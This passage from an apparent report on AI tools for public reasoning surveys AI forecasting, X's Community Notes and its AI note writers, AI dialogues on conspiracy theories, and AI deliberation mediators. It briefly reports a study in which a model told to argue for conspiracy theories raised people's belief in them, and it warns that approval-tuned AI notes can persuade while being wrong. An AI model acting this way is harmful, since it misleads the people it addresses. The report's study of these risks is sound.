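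AI forecasters have also done well in open competition. On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether a hantavirus outbreak on a ship would spread to at least five people who hadn't been on board. Jeffrey Liang built the winner in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars and beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million. The win is less impressive than it sounds, because many of the world's best forecasters don't enter and luck can matter a lot in a single season.

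For the proposal, price and speed may matter more than a narrow lead in accuracy. According to the Hindustan Times article, a forecast from human superforecasters costs more than $10,000 and takes a week, while one from FutureSearch costs a few dollars and takes ten minutes. A ministry that would never commission a panel for a minor decision could afford hundreds of AI forecasts.

### Rare, distant and conditional questions

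Existing benchmarks provide little evidence of how well AI makes the forecasts that would help most with AI risk. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) criticizes them for including chess ratings and podcast rankings. The Metaculus Cup covers about four months. A government deciding whether to restrict AI development needs forecasts of unprecedented events, perhaps decades away, and of the effects of its own choices.

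Brier scores are a poor measure of skill at forecasting rare events. If a disaster has a 1% chance, a forecaster who says 1% has an expected score of 0.0099, and one who says it is impossible has 0.0100. A system could therefore rank near the top of a leaderboard while ignoring every small chance of disaster. About half of the platform questions in Dominus's data already had a probability within five points of 0% or 100%, so a good average score there doesn't show skill at forecasting unlikely events.

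Forecasting distant events is hard to improve at, because forecasters learn by seeing how their predictions turned out, and a forecast about 2050 can't teach anyone much before then. Sempere (2023), in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI*, adds that habits which work over months, such as assuming that things will change more slowly than you think, may fail over decades. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* found that most past long-range forecasts were too vague to score or didn't state how confident the forecasters were, so they don't settle how accurate such forecasts are.

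Simulated worlds partly avoid the wait for real events to resolve. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) used Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations grow, trade and fight. AI models read a report on the game at turn 60 and forecast events up to turn 270. Nine models' average Brier score worsened from 0.205 for questions 30 turns ahead to 0.264 for those 210 turns ahead, which is worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. The models also underestimated disasters. In the longest forecasts, the treasury fell below their 10th-percentile estimate about half the time, when it should have done so only 10% of the time. But a game with fixed rules and scripted opponents is a crude stand-in for the world, and model rankings in the game agreed only moderately with those on ForecastBench. Newer models have also overtaken GPT-5.1, one of the models tested.

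Advice requires conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a catastrophe if governments agree to a pause and the chance if they don't. The difference between the two doesn't measure the effect of the pause, because governments may agree to one only after a frightening accident. Pauses would then be associated with higher risk even if they reduced it. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports, from conversations at the Forecasting Research Institute, that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them in about late 2025. Experts there thought the systems had improved but were still worse than superforecasters.

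Researchers can check cause and effect in a game by reloading a saved position, changing one thing and playing on. Lee and colleagues switched one civilisation's government to a republic and asked Claude Opus 4.5 what would follow. Its Brier score was 0.360, worse than the 0.169 it got on ordinary questions. Using the same kind of conditional wording without a real change hardly affected the score, so the wording alone doesn't explain the failure. They describe these trials as demonstrations, too small to settle how well models handle such questions.

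People can also break a distant question into nearer ones. Between 2022 and 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute interviewed 24 people, mostly experts, to build "conditional trees" about AI risk, which link a distant catastrophe to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. Forecasters will be able to see whether the earlier events happen, but they still have to judge how much each one changes the chance of the catastrophe. *The near-term potential of AI forecasting* concludes that valuable questions like these need something closer to a research project than a few hours of estimation.

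The software gives an answer anyway. Hanania's *A New AI Forecasting Tool, BAAJA, and Spanish Elections* describes a demonstration of Metaculus's Autocast tool in which one question was whether AI will kill 80% of humanity by 2100. The tool's answer will look as precise as a forecast of next month's oil price, although no track record supports it.

### How well people have forecast AI progress

AI itself has been unusually hard to forecast. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought 80 experts and 89 superforecasters together in a tournament on long-term risks. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of their forecasts that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Both were badly wrong on some of the AI questions. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical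 Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). Those forecasts have Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports that in February 2026 the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the human score on ForecastBench by 2028. The institute announced likely parity that July. Its own projection from October 2025, a straight line through past scores, was much closer, at late 2026. Astral Codex Ten also counts it as a failure that in the summer of 2026 leading human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, within the year.

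Forecasters disagree about the explanation. The method that usually wins, starting from the historical rate of change and adjusting slightly, may fail in a field where computing power and investment grow exponentially. Or forecasters may have made one large mistake that affected many questions, because most AI abilities advance together, in which case their next forecasts could be fine. According to the institute's researchers, telling an AI forecaster to assume rapid progress doesn't help, because the forecaster raises all its numbers without working out what that progress would lead to.

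This somewhat weakens the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction risk, because many of them reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes. It doesn't show that the higher estimates are right, because someone can underestimate an AI's skill at mathematics and still be correct that people would keep control of it.

### Automated scenario planning

A probability is little help to an official who hasn't thought of the right question. Scenario planning explores how events might unfold, but organisations usually do it in expensive workshops. Forethought proposes to automate it. A user might enter "two governments agree to a six-month pause" and settle a few details, such as who inspects whom. The software would identify the main actors, and AI models would play them step by step while another model, the "game master", decided what each move led to. The software would run the scenario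 hundreds of times, count how often each ending occurred and report which early decisions affected the outcome.

Mantic, a British AI forecasting start-up, already sells a large American company scenarios of how regulation in its industry could develop, according to The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*.

The output is much harder to check than a forecast. If the pause collapses in 40 of 100 runs, the 40% describes the simulator and may have little to do with how real governments would behave. If governments in this position would cheat 30% of the time but the game master makes them cheat 10% of the time, running the story 10,000 times would only produce the wrong figure more precisely. A scenario also contains dozens of linked claims, so one that proves half right is hard to score. Users can't judge it by how convincing it sounds, because a coherent story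 can be improbable. Reboot's *The future is constructed, not predicted* makes this complaint about a narrative report on the future of AI, and adds that such stories can leave readers feeling hopeless.

Forethought suggests testing the method on historical cases, but a model whose training data includes how the Cuban missile crisis ended has the same leakage problem as any backtest. A better check would compare the near-term parts of each scenario with events as they happen. The Metaculus review describes another approach, which builds the scenarios out of forecasts. The software forecasts a set of questions, picks answers at random according to those probabilities, and then forecasts what would follow from them. At least the first steps of each scenario would then come from a system with a track record. Until better tests exist, automated scenarios are mainly useful for bringing up possibilities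 that planners had missed.

### When a forecast changes the event

A forecast about people, unlike one about the weather, can affect what happens if those who can influence the event see it, believe it and would act differently because of it. Benchmarks don't measure this effect because almost nobody acts on the answers in them. It would come up constantly for a tool that advised governments.

Some forecasts cause the outcome they predict. In the earlier example of two companies that each prefer to pause if the other does, each will pause if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so. If a forecaster they both trust announces an 80% chance that each will pause, both will pause, but if the forecast is 20%, both will race. Both forecasts get a Brier score of 0.04, although the companies are much better off if they both pause. Rewarding accuracy therefore gives the forecaster no reason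 to prefer the better outcome.

Other forecasts lead people to prevent what was predicted. If a trusted system puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 30% and governments act in time to prevent it, that forecast scores worse than a forecast of 1% would have. After a few such successful warnings, the system would look alarmist. Asking for two forecasts, one if governments act and one if they don't, would make the scoring much fairer, but AI systems have so far done poorly at conditional forecasts.

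## Tools that check claims and rate sources

Many public mistakes are about things that have already happened, such as what a study found or where a photograph comes from. The best-documented system for correcting them is Community Notes, on the social network X. Volunteers write short corrections to misleading posts, and other volunteers' ratings decide which ones everybody sees. The system began in January 2021 as Birdwatch, when X was still called Twitter. AI systems have also written notes since September 2025.

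### How the bridging algorithm works

If a simple vote decided which notes appeared, the larger political camp would win. X uses a bridging algorithm instead, a ranking rule that rewards content approved by people who usually disagree. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original version, which they built at Twitter. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0, and the software predicts each rating as a sum:

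predicted rating = overall mean + rater term + note term + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The overall mean reflects how generous raters are in general, and the rater term reflects how generous this particular rater is. The product of the viewpoints is positive when the rater and note lean the same way and negative when they lean opposite ways. The note term is the helpfulness that remains after the software accounts for these three factors. Only the note term counts towards whether the note is shown, and in 2022 it had to reach 0.40.

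Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, every rater term is 0, and 90% of raters have a viewpoint of +1 while 10% have −1. Note A appeals to the majority's viewpoint, and note B is useful to nearly everyone.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Note term | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Note's viewpoint | 0.6 | 0.05 |
| Predicted rating from the majority | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Predicted rating from the minority | −0.35 | 0.60 |
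| Average over all raters | 0.73 | 0.69 |

Note A wins on the average, but X would show only note B, because 0.45 is above the threshold and 0.05 is far below it. (The formula is a plain sum, so a prediction can fall below 0 although no actual rating can.)

The software searches for the set of numbers that best reproduces all the ratings, with a penalty for large numbers. The penalty on note terms is five times the penalty on viewpoints, so if only one side likes a note, the software attributes the support to viewpoint and leaves the note term low. The resulting viewpoint scale closely matches left-right politics, although the software receives no data on anyone's politics.

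X has since raised the minimum number of ratings a note needs to appear, from five to about ten, and added a filter that holds back notes whose early support comes from one side.

### What notes do to belief and sharing

In April 2022 Wojcik and colleagues surveyed 15,935 Twitter users, showing some a misleading post alone and others the same post with a note. Notes favoured by the algorithm made people about 26% less likely to agree with the post's main claim, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier round, notes chosen by the bridging method reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful.

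The result depended on the survey question, and notes had no significant effect when it asked whether the post was "accurate". Wojcik and colleagues suspect that some people accept that a specific claim is false but still feel the post expresses a larger truth.

Notes also reduce sharing. In 2022 Twitter reported from internal data that people who saw a note were 15–35% less likely to like or retweet the post. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) summarises outside studies that found larger effects. Slaughter and colleagues found 46% fewer reposts after a note appeared. Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average and roughly doubled the odds that the author would delete the post. Allen and colleagues judged 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines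 to be entirely accurate, but the sample predates AI-written notes and covers a subject on which good sources are easy to find.

A note can't undo sharing that happened before it appeared. R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of seven months of data, found that notes that got a verdict took about six hours to get it, and that time starts only after someone has noticed the post and written the note. If a post would have had 1,000 reposts without a note and 800 of them came before the note appeared, a 46% drop in the rest would prevent only 92.

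### Why most notes never appear

R Street Institute counted 423,915 Community Notes on X between September 2025 and March 2026. X showed readers about one in ten of them. The rate was 8.9% for notes written by people and 18.0% for notes written by AI systems.

Many of these notes received too few ratings to get a verdict. Miller and colleagues, who work on Community Notes at X, report that 54% of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings. Others were approved by many raters, but only on one side. This doesn't always mean that the other side objected, because its members may not have rated the note.

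The bridging rule stops a majority from pushing a note through, but it also lets an organised minority block one. Columbia Journalism Review's *As Tech Companies Further Embrace Community Notes, Tow Center Speaks to Contributors* describes a note refuting a claim that Jacqueline Kennedy had sought methamphetamine disguised as vitamin injections. The note reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account that posted the claim then asked more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate it unhelpful, and about a day later the note lost that status. The timing doesn't prove that the appeal caused this, but the researchers found at least twenty similar appeals by that channel and one other.

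This limits what notes could do about AI risk. People who fear AI and people who don't could both approve a note showing that a post had misquoted a laboratory's incident report, because both can read the report. They almost certainly wouldn't both approve a note on how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, since the two camps in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment understood each other's arguments and still disagreed.

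### AI systems as note writers

Anyone can now connect an AI system to Community Notes to write notes, although people still do all the rating. X limits how many notes each system can write a day according to its hit rate. This is the number of its notes that were shown minus the number that raters rejected, divided by all its notes except those with too few ratings to judge. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500. Human writers would score about 1.4% on this measure.

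The largest AI note writer belongs to X and runs mainly on versions of its Grok model. One model predicts which posts could earn a note that X would show. Grok then researches those posts and drafts notes, and other models reject drafts that they predict will fail. After submitting a note, the system checks its ratings every minute and deletes the note if it seems likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. Over four weeks in June 2026, the system received 682,889 posts from the widest feed. It drafted notes on 76,787 of them and submitted notes on 8,981, and raters approved notes on 946.

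Within a year, AI systems were writing many of X's Community Notes. R Street Institute counted 93 AI notes in September 2025 and 8,109 in February 2026. Mantzarlis (2025) reported in *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* that an AI account called Zesty Walnut Grackle was the most prolific writer in autumn 2025. In an early count, Columbia Journalism Review found that eight AI accounts wrote 5–10% of the publicly shown notes each day. In the first three weeks of May 2026, eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of publicly shown notes, according to Indicator's *8 AI bots now write 50% of X's Community Notes*. In June, X's own system alone wrote 52%.

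The AI notes' higher display rate doesn't prove that they are better, because AI systems choose their posts carefully. For a fairer test, Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, compared 1,614 notes from an AI writer they built with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X showed 13.1% of the AI notes and 18.0% of the human notes. But the AI could see a post only after enough users had flagged it, so its notes usually came later and received a median of 22 ratings, against 51 for the human notes. The algorithm marks down notes with few ratings.

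When Li and Bakker compared individual ratings, left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher. The advantage was about ten percentage points among centrists and smaller on the right. By topic, it was large for health claims and conspiracy theories, and close to zero for posts about AI-generated content, where there is often no authoritative source to cite. When they counted only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes still had a slightly higher helpfulness score (0.21 against 0.18).

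X says that AI notes add to human ones, and the number of notes shown per day grew by 86% between September 2025 and September 2026. But if X's own system still wrote 52% of them in September 2026, all other writers together produced about 11% fewer shown notes than human writers had a year earlier (1.86 × 0.48 ≈ 0.89). AI may not have caused the drop. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* reports that between 30,000 and 40,000 people a month wrote notes in 2024 and that the number mostly fell afterwards. Human output also held steady until at least March 2026, by R Street Institute's count. Still, 42% of the posts with a visible note had no human-written proposal. Miller and colleagues take this to mean that people saw the AI note and were satisfied, but it could also mean that no volunteer was looking at those posts.

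Combining human and AI writing has worked less well so far. In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which Grok drafts and then revises after suggestions from volunteers. De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes in *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*. The suggestions improved the notes, especially when an experienced contributor challenged the draft's main claim. But X showed only 1.8% of the collaborative notes, mainly because too few people took part. It showed 14.1% of ordinary AI notes and 9.0% of human notes.

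Every part of X's system is designed to win raters' approval, which is only a proxy for accuracy. Raters praise AI notes for their directness, sources and neutral tone, but a wrong note can have all three. Approval may have been a better sign of accuracy when volunteers wrote the notes, because nobody was tuning thousands of drafts a week to raters' tastes. An independent accuracy check on a random sample of recent AI notes would help settle this.

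### Conversations about conspiracy theories

A note gives every reader the same few sentences, whereas a language model can respond to each person's own reasons. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each described the theory and the evidence for it, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. The model tried to talk some participants out of the theory and discussed an unrelated subject with the others. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average in the first group compared with the second, and the effect was just as strong two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

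The same researchers later varied how the model argued, and the effect largely disappeared when they told it not to use facts and evidence. This suggests that the information mattered more than politeness or patience. But in a 2026 study, Costello and other colleagues told a model to argue for conspiracy theories, and it raised belief about as much as a debunking model lowered it. The same skill can therefore correct or spread false beliefs depending on who instructs the model, which makes AI persuasion a danger.

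Participants in these trials were also paid to have the conversation, so the trials probably overstate what a voluntary tool would achieve. Someone who is sure that the government staged an attack has little reason to open an app that will argue otherwise. A note on a post, by contrast, reaches people who never asked for a correction.

### Track records, origins and rhetoric

Forethought's sketches include three more ambitious tools for checking claims. Forethought presents them as designs, but each has a working counterpart, at least in a narrow form.

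Reliability tracking would show how accurate a person or organisation has been on a given topic, with a warning if the record is bad. Forecasting platforms already keep such records for forecasters, and Community Notes keeps them for its writers. Of the human writers active in June 2026, 3.5% had earned "top writer" status. Politicians and newspapers are harder to score, because the result depends on which of their statements somebody checks. For example, two senators might each make 1,000 claims a year, 50 of them false. If checkers pick 100 suspicious claims by the first senator and find 40 false, she will score 60% for accuracy. If they pick 100 of the second senator's claims at random, he will score about 95%.

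Provenance tracing would follow a claim back to its source. X's AI writer does a small part of this. When a note says that someone took a photograph out of context, one of its models compares screenshots of the post and the cited page, and rejects the note unless the same image appears in both. The Future of Life Foundation was still offering prizes for a general version in mid-2026.

Rhetoric highlighting would flag sentences that persuade by misleading or that misrepresent the work they cite. The most similar tool on X is a model that predicts whether a draft note addresses a post's claims without adding opinion. Its task is easier because it only has to judge a few sentences with a single purpose.

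### Who decides which facts matter

Critics object that a tool that states only true facts still has to choose which ones to state. Suppose a post correctly says that burglaries in a city rose 10% this year. One note might add that they are still half as common as in 2010, and another that the police solved fewer of them than ever. Both notes could be true but would leave readers with opposite impressions.

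AI writers make this kind of choice often. In R Street Institute's data, they marked 80.3% of their notes as supplying missing context, compared with 59.5% for human writers. Raters most often criticized AI notes as unnecessary. The choice of posts also matters, and Indicator found that the AI accounts' topics and languages reflected how their operators had set them up. Individual biases partly cancel out when tens of thousands of people write the notes, but much less so with eight accounts. The owner of the largest account also runs the platform and sets the scoring rules.

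The usual reply is that anyone can inspect the rules. X publishes the algorithm and the rating data for this purpose, and outsiders use them. De and colleagues ran X's scoring code on the full history of ratings in less than a day, and Indicator used the same data for its finding about the eight accounts. X has also released the code and prompts of its own AI writer, and few newspapers disclose as much about how they check facts.

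This is a good answer to the charge that X secretly favours one side in the scoring. It is a weaker answer to concerns about salience, because an auditor can confirm that a note passed the published test without learning why the AI system mentioned one fact and left out another. Auditors can still look for patterns across thousands of notes, such as whether an AI writer corrects one party's exaggerations more readily than the other's. But they would then have to decide how often each party exaggerates, which is itself disputed.

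## AI mediators in group deliberation

People who disagree about the facts can sometimes still agree on what to do. For example, one sceptic in the Forecasting Research Institute's experiment thought that a low estimate of the danger from AI and a much higher one called for the same policy. Some deliberation tools propose a text to the group to find this kind of agreement, and others help members talk to each other.

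Discussions of these tools often confuse four outcomes: people liking a statement, moving closer in opinion, understanding their opponents better, and making a binding decision as a group. The earlier outcomes can occur without the later ones. Experiments have shown that people like AI-written statements and that their opinions move somewhat closer immediately after the discussion. There is weaker evidence that people understand their opponents better. The closest any trial came to a binding decision was dividing a few thousand dollars between charities.

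### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind built and tested with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They named it after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, call it a "caucus mediator", which hears each person privately and then makes a proposal intended to suit everyone.

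A group of about five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person spends five minutes writing a private opinion, usually a short paragraph. A language model reads the opinions and drafts many group statements, for example 32. A second model, called the reward model, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the drafts. The software uses these predicted rankings as votes in an election and shows the group the top drafts.

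The members then rank those drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the winner. The machine uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the group votes again. Finally, each member chooses between the original winner and the revised one. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

The voting rule matters because a language model often produces several drafts that say nearly the same thing. Suppose three of five people want a lower voting age, and each has a different favourite among three similar drafts supporting it. The other two people prefer a draft against it. If the software counted only first choices, the draft against would win with two votes to one for each of the others, although a majority prefers any of the others to it. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) gives the Schulze method as an example of a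 suitable rule. It compares the drafts in pairs, so one of the three similar drafts would win.

An earlier version of the system combined predicted scores instead of rankings. Scores give an advantage to anyone who exaggerates how strongly they feel, which rankings partly prevent. When the researchers removed different parts of the system, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the group's approval. Much of the system's success therefore seems to come from choosing well among drafts.

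### Whether people like the statements

Tessler and colleagues compared the AI mediator with human mediators by forming 75 groups of six and picking one member of each at random to mediate. These human mediators received training and could earn a bonus for each statement the group preferred. The other members preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI wrote longer statements, about 126 words compared with 105, but people still endorsed them more strongly after the researchers adjusted for length.

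The 155 outside raters also found the machine's statements clearer and more informative than the human mediators'. Their ratings did not differ significantly on how fairly the statements summarised the group's opinions or whether they included the minority's view. The human mediators were amateurs with no chance to revise their statements after criticism, so the result doesn't show that the machine would beat a professional. The machine took seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

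Criticism improved the statements. In three large samples, people preferred the revised version 64–68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because it came later or because they had put effort into the process, so the researchers ran a test with another 245 people. Everyone wrote criticisms, but the machine ignored them when drafting some of the statements. People ranked the statements that used their criticisms higher.

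### Whether opinions move closer

Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question. In a group of five, a 3–2 split gives a gap of 20 points (60% minus 40%), and a 4–1 split gives 60. After people used the machine, the average gap grew by about eight points. That is roughly equal to one person in every five discussions switching sides and turning a 3–2 split into a 4–1 split. In one sample, the share of groups with everyone on the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

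Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions without seeing any group statement, and their level of agreement didn't change, so reading opposing views was not enough to increase agreement. But the benefit may not depend on AI. In an exploratory analysis, opinions seemed to converge similarly when the human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

The researchers also checked whether the machine's statements left out minority opinions, using software that places a text on a scale between the two sides of a question. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in those revised after the criticisms. Although minorities gained influence over the text, people moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority. The majority grew in 29–32% of the discussions and the minority in 20–26%.

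Most volunteers in online studies are not typical of the country, so the team also held a virtual citizens' assembly. Its 200 members matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, social class and region. They met for an hour a week over three weeks in 2023 and discussed nine questions. On five of the questions, the groups tended to move in the same direction.

| Position | Support before | Support after | Strength of evidence |
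|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% | Strong |
| Make it easier to enter the UK as an asylum seeker | 39% | 51% | Strong |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% | Marginal |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% | Marginal |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% | Marginal |

Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly also lacked the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies normally provide. Because all of its groups used the AI mediator, the results can't separate the effect of mediation from the effect of spending an hour thinking about politics.

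James Fishkin, a professor at Stanford, has long studied how opinions change in deliberation without AI. In his deliberative polls, a random sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefing material, discusses the issues in moderated small groups, questions experts, then answers the survey again. Fishkin (2025) argues in *Trust in the Demos Isn’t Naive — It’s Empirical* that evidence from real cases shows such deliberation can reduce polarisation. In 2019 he and his colleagues brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend to discuss five national issues. The participants' policy views became much less polarised than those of a control group, and the two groups still voted differently about a year later.

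That is better evidence of a lasting effect than there is for the Habermas Machine, whose participants answered the final survey as soon as they finished. But a weekend with experts and fellow citizens is a much larger intervention than 15 minutes of typing, so the results don't show which method has more effect per hour. The two-month effect of AI conversations on conspiracy beliefs doesn't show that AI mediation has a lasting effect, because those conversations dealt mainly with facts, while an argument about asylum is partly about values.

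### Whether people understand their opponents

People can endorse the same statement without learning why the others think as they do. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) notes that the Habermas Machine doesn't let participants interact directly. Tessler and colleagues accept that their method may lose some benefits of meeting in person, such as body language and the chance to form relationships. *Computation and Deliberation*, in Communications of the ACM, argues that AI should strengthen this human side of democracy.

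Other systems help people while they talk. In *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023) gave one person in a divisive online conversation an AI assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which the person could use, edit or ignore. The partner reported a better conversation, and both people became more willing to let political opponents express and argue for their views. Neither side's policy positions changed. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, brought positions closer without any conversation.

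A more recent system prepares people before they meet. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) had 1,173 Americans discuss a policy, such as police use of facial recognition, in groups of three. Beforehand, some spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions alone in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

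The groups that had used the chatbot had better discussions, with 62% of them scoring above the median group that had watched the video. Groups scored higher for things like giving reasons and respecting counterarguments. The gain came from groups whose members disagreed, which is where a tool is most useful. However, the same AI model that had run the chatbot also scored the discussions. The researchers checked a sample of 108 messages by hand and found the scores reliable.

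Before the discussion, the chatbot's users also said they understood the other side's reasoning better than people who had watched the video did, but afterwards the two groups no longer differed significantly. Li and colleagues suggest that the video group caught up by talking to real opponents. The total change in policy opinion was also about the same in all conditions. The chatbot may therefore mostly have given people the benefits of an ordinary conversation earlier, although it did improve the conversation itself.

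### From a better discussion to a better decision

AI facilitators can also help a group choose between options. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026) gave 138 groups of three a hiring problem with a right answer. Each member knew some facts that the others didn't, and each member's facts pointed to a different candidate, so they had to share what they knew to find the best one. Groups often fail to do this, as US agencies famously did when each held clues to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

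Groups of three had to choose a candidate, and some had an AI facilitator that didn't know the right answer. It summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and argued against hasty agreement. All three members chose the right candidate in 56.5% of the facilitated groups, compared with 32.6% of the others. Some of that gain may have come from winning over a last dissenter, because the facilitated groups were more often unanimous and a group in which only two members chose correctly counted as a failure. But groups that received the AI's messages in the shared chat also revealed more private facts about the best candidate (2.3 on average, against 1.7).

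In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026) asked groups of three to discuss for five minutes how to divide money between charities, a choice with no right answer. Real donations totalled $7,200, and groups that agreed more had more say in where the money went. Across two experiments with 879 people, AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement. There was little room for improvement, because in the first round the median group scored 91 out of 100 for agreement after its discussion.

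The AI facilitator did not make participation more equal, and people wrote slightly fewer messages with it. Participants still preferred having it, often because they thought it included everyone, so their satisfaction was a poor guide to whether it had worked.

A real public decision also needs an institution that will carry it out. In the early 2000s, Americans began to question the rules for allocating donated kidneys. Patients, doctors and advocates argued over the trade-offs, and it took 20 years in all for the authorities to adopt a new formula with ten variables. Tessler and colleagues (2026) use this case to show how much time AI mediation might save. It might save much of the time spent collecting views and drafting compromises, but nobody has measured how much of the 20 years went on those tasks and how much went on getting the authorities to act.

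### Representing a group that doesn't agree

The Habermas Machine produces one statement for everyone. If a group is deeply divided, it may be more honest to publish several statements that show the main views. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) shows how to choose them fairly. Social choice is the theory of combining individual preferences into a collective result. "Generative" means that a language model can write new options, so the choice isn't limited to a fixed list as it is in a normal election.

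Suppose 100 people have given their opinions and there is room for five statements, so each statement should represent 20 people. The software first looks for the statement that gets the strongest support from any 20 people, judged by the least enthusiastic of the 20. It matches those people with the statement and sets them aside, then repeats the process with the remaining people until everyone has a statement. A language model writes the statements and predicts how much each person would like them.

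The method guarantees a form of proportional representation. If 20 or more people would all rate some possible statement at least 8 out of 10, at least one of them gets a statement they rate 8 or higher. In the first round in which the software picks any of these people, they are all still available, so it could choose the statement they all rate that highly. It chooses a different statement only if all 20 people it assigns to that statement rate it at least 8. Either way, everyone it picks in that round gets a statement they rate 8 or higher.

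The guarantee covers every statement that somebody could write, not just those that participants proposed. But it protects groups rather than individuals, so if exactly 20 people share a view, the rule requires only one of them to get a statement they like. If 30 people share it, at least 11 must get one. The guarantee also assumes that the model predicts people's ratings correctly and finds the best statement each time, which real models do only approximately. The five statements give a fair picture of opinion but are not an agreement, because two of them may contradict each other. *Generative Social Choice* (2025), a follow-up, notes that Fish and colleagues used the method to summarise American views on chatbot personalisation in five statements.

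Another problem in large groups is that people have to keep reading and responding. *Habermolt* (2026) describes a system that gives each person an AI representative to deliberate for them. This saves time but adds another source of error. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports that AI groups can exaggerate how much people agree, so AI representatives could reach a consensus that the people they represent would reject.

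### Whether agreed statements are bland

An AI mediator that selects statements by how much approval they get might choose one that says very little. For example, "Parking should be fair to all residents" would probably win more votes than any actual rule for sharing a car park. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* acknowledges this weakness in Habermolt, whose ranking method can favour bland, unobjectionable statements that nobody can act on.

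Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, tested whether ambiguity helps the Habermas Machine's statements win support. They had AI models play people with different backgrounds and judge whether each statement allowed various concrete actions. They scored a statement as more ambiguous the more these simulated people disagreed. In groups that had started out divided, ambiguous statements didn't win over opponents and mainly turned strong agreement into slight agreement or neutrality. The team also found no sign in four public online consultations that ambiguity helped proposals win support from both sides.

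This suggests that vague statements offer the machine little advantage. However, the simulated judgements correlated only moderately with those of real people (0.48) in the one area where the team compared them, and one of the researchers had helped to build the Habermas Machine. A statement can also be clear but trivial. A call for the government to publish prison statistics every month is precise, but it leaves open how many people should be in prison.

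Some philosophers object to making consensus the goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that Habermas didn't think deliberation should aim at consensus. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can describe a range of views, and that people may endorse it as the outcome of a fair process even if they don't fully agree with it. This defence is reasonable, but it makes the approval ratings harder to interpret. High approval might mean that people agree on a policy, or only that they accept a description of their disagreement.

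### Who steers the group

The model that drafts the group's statements could bias the group towards a particular view. Tessler and colleagues tested whether groups moved further towards one side when more of the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant relationship. In the assembly, support grew both for easier asylum and for national pride, so the shifts didn't all favour the same political camp.

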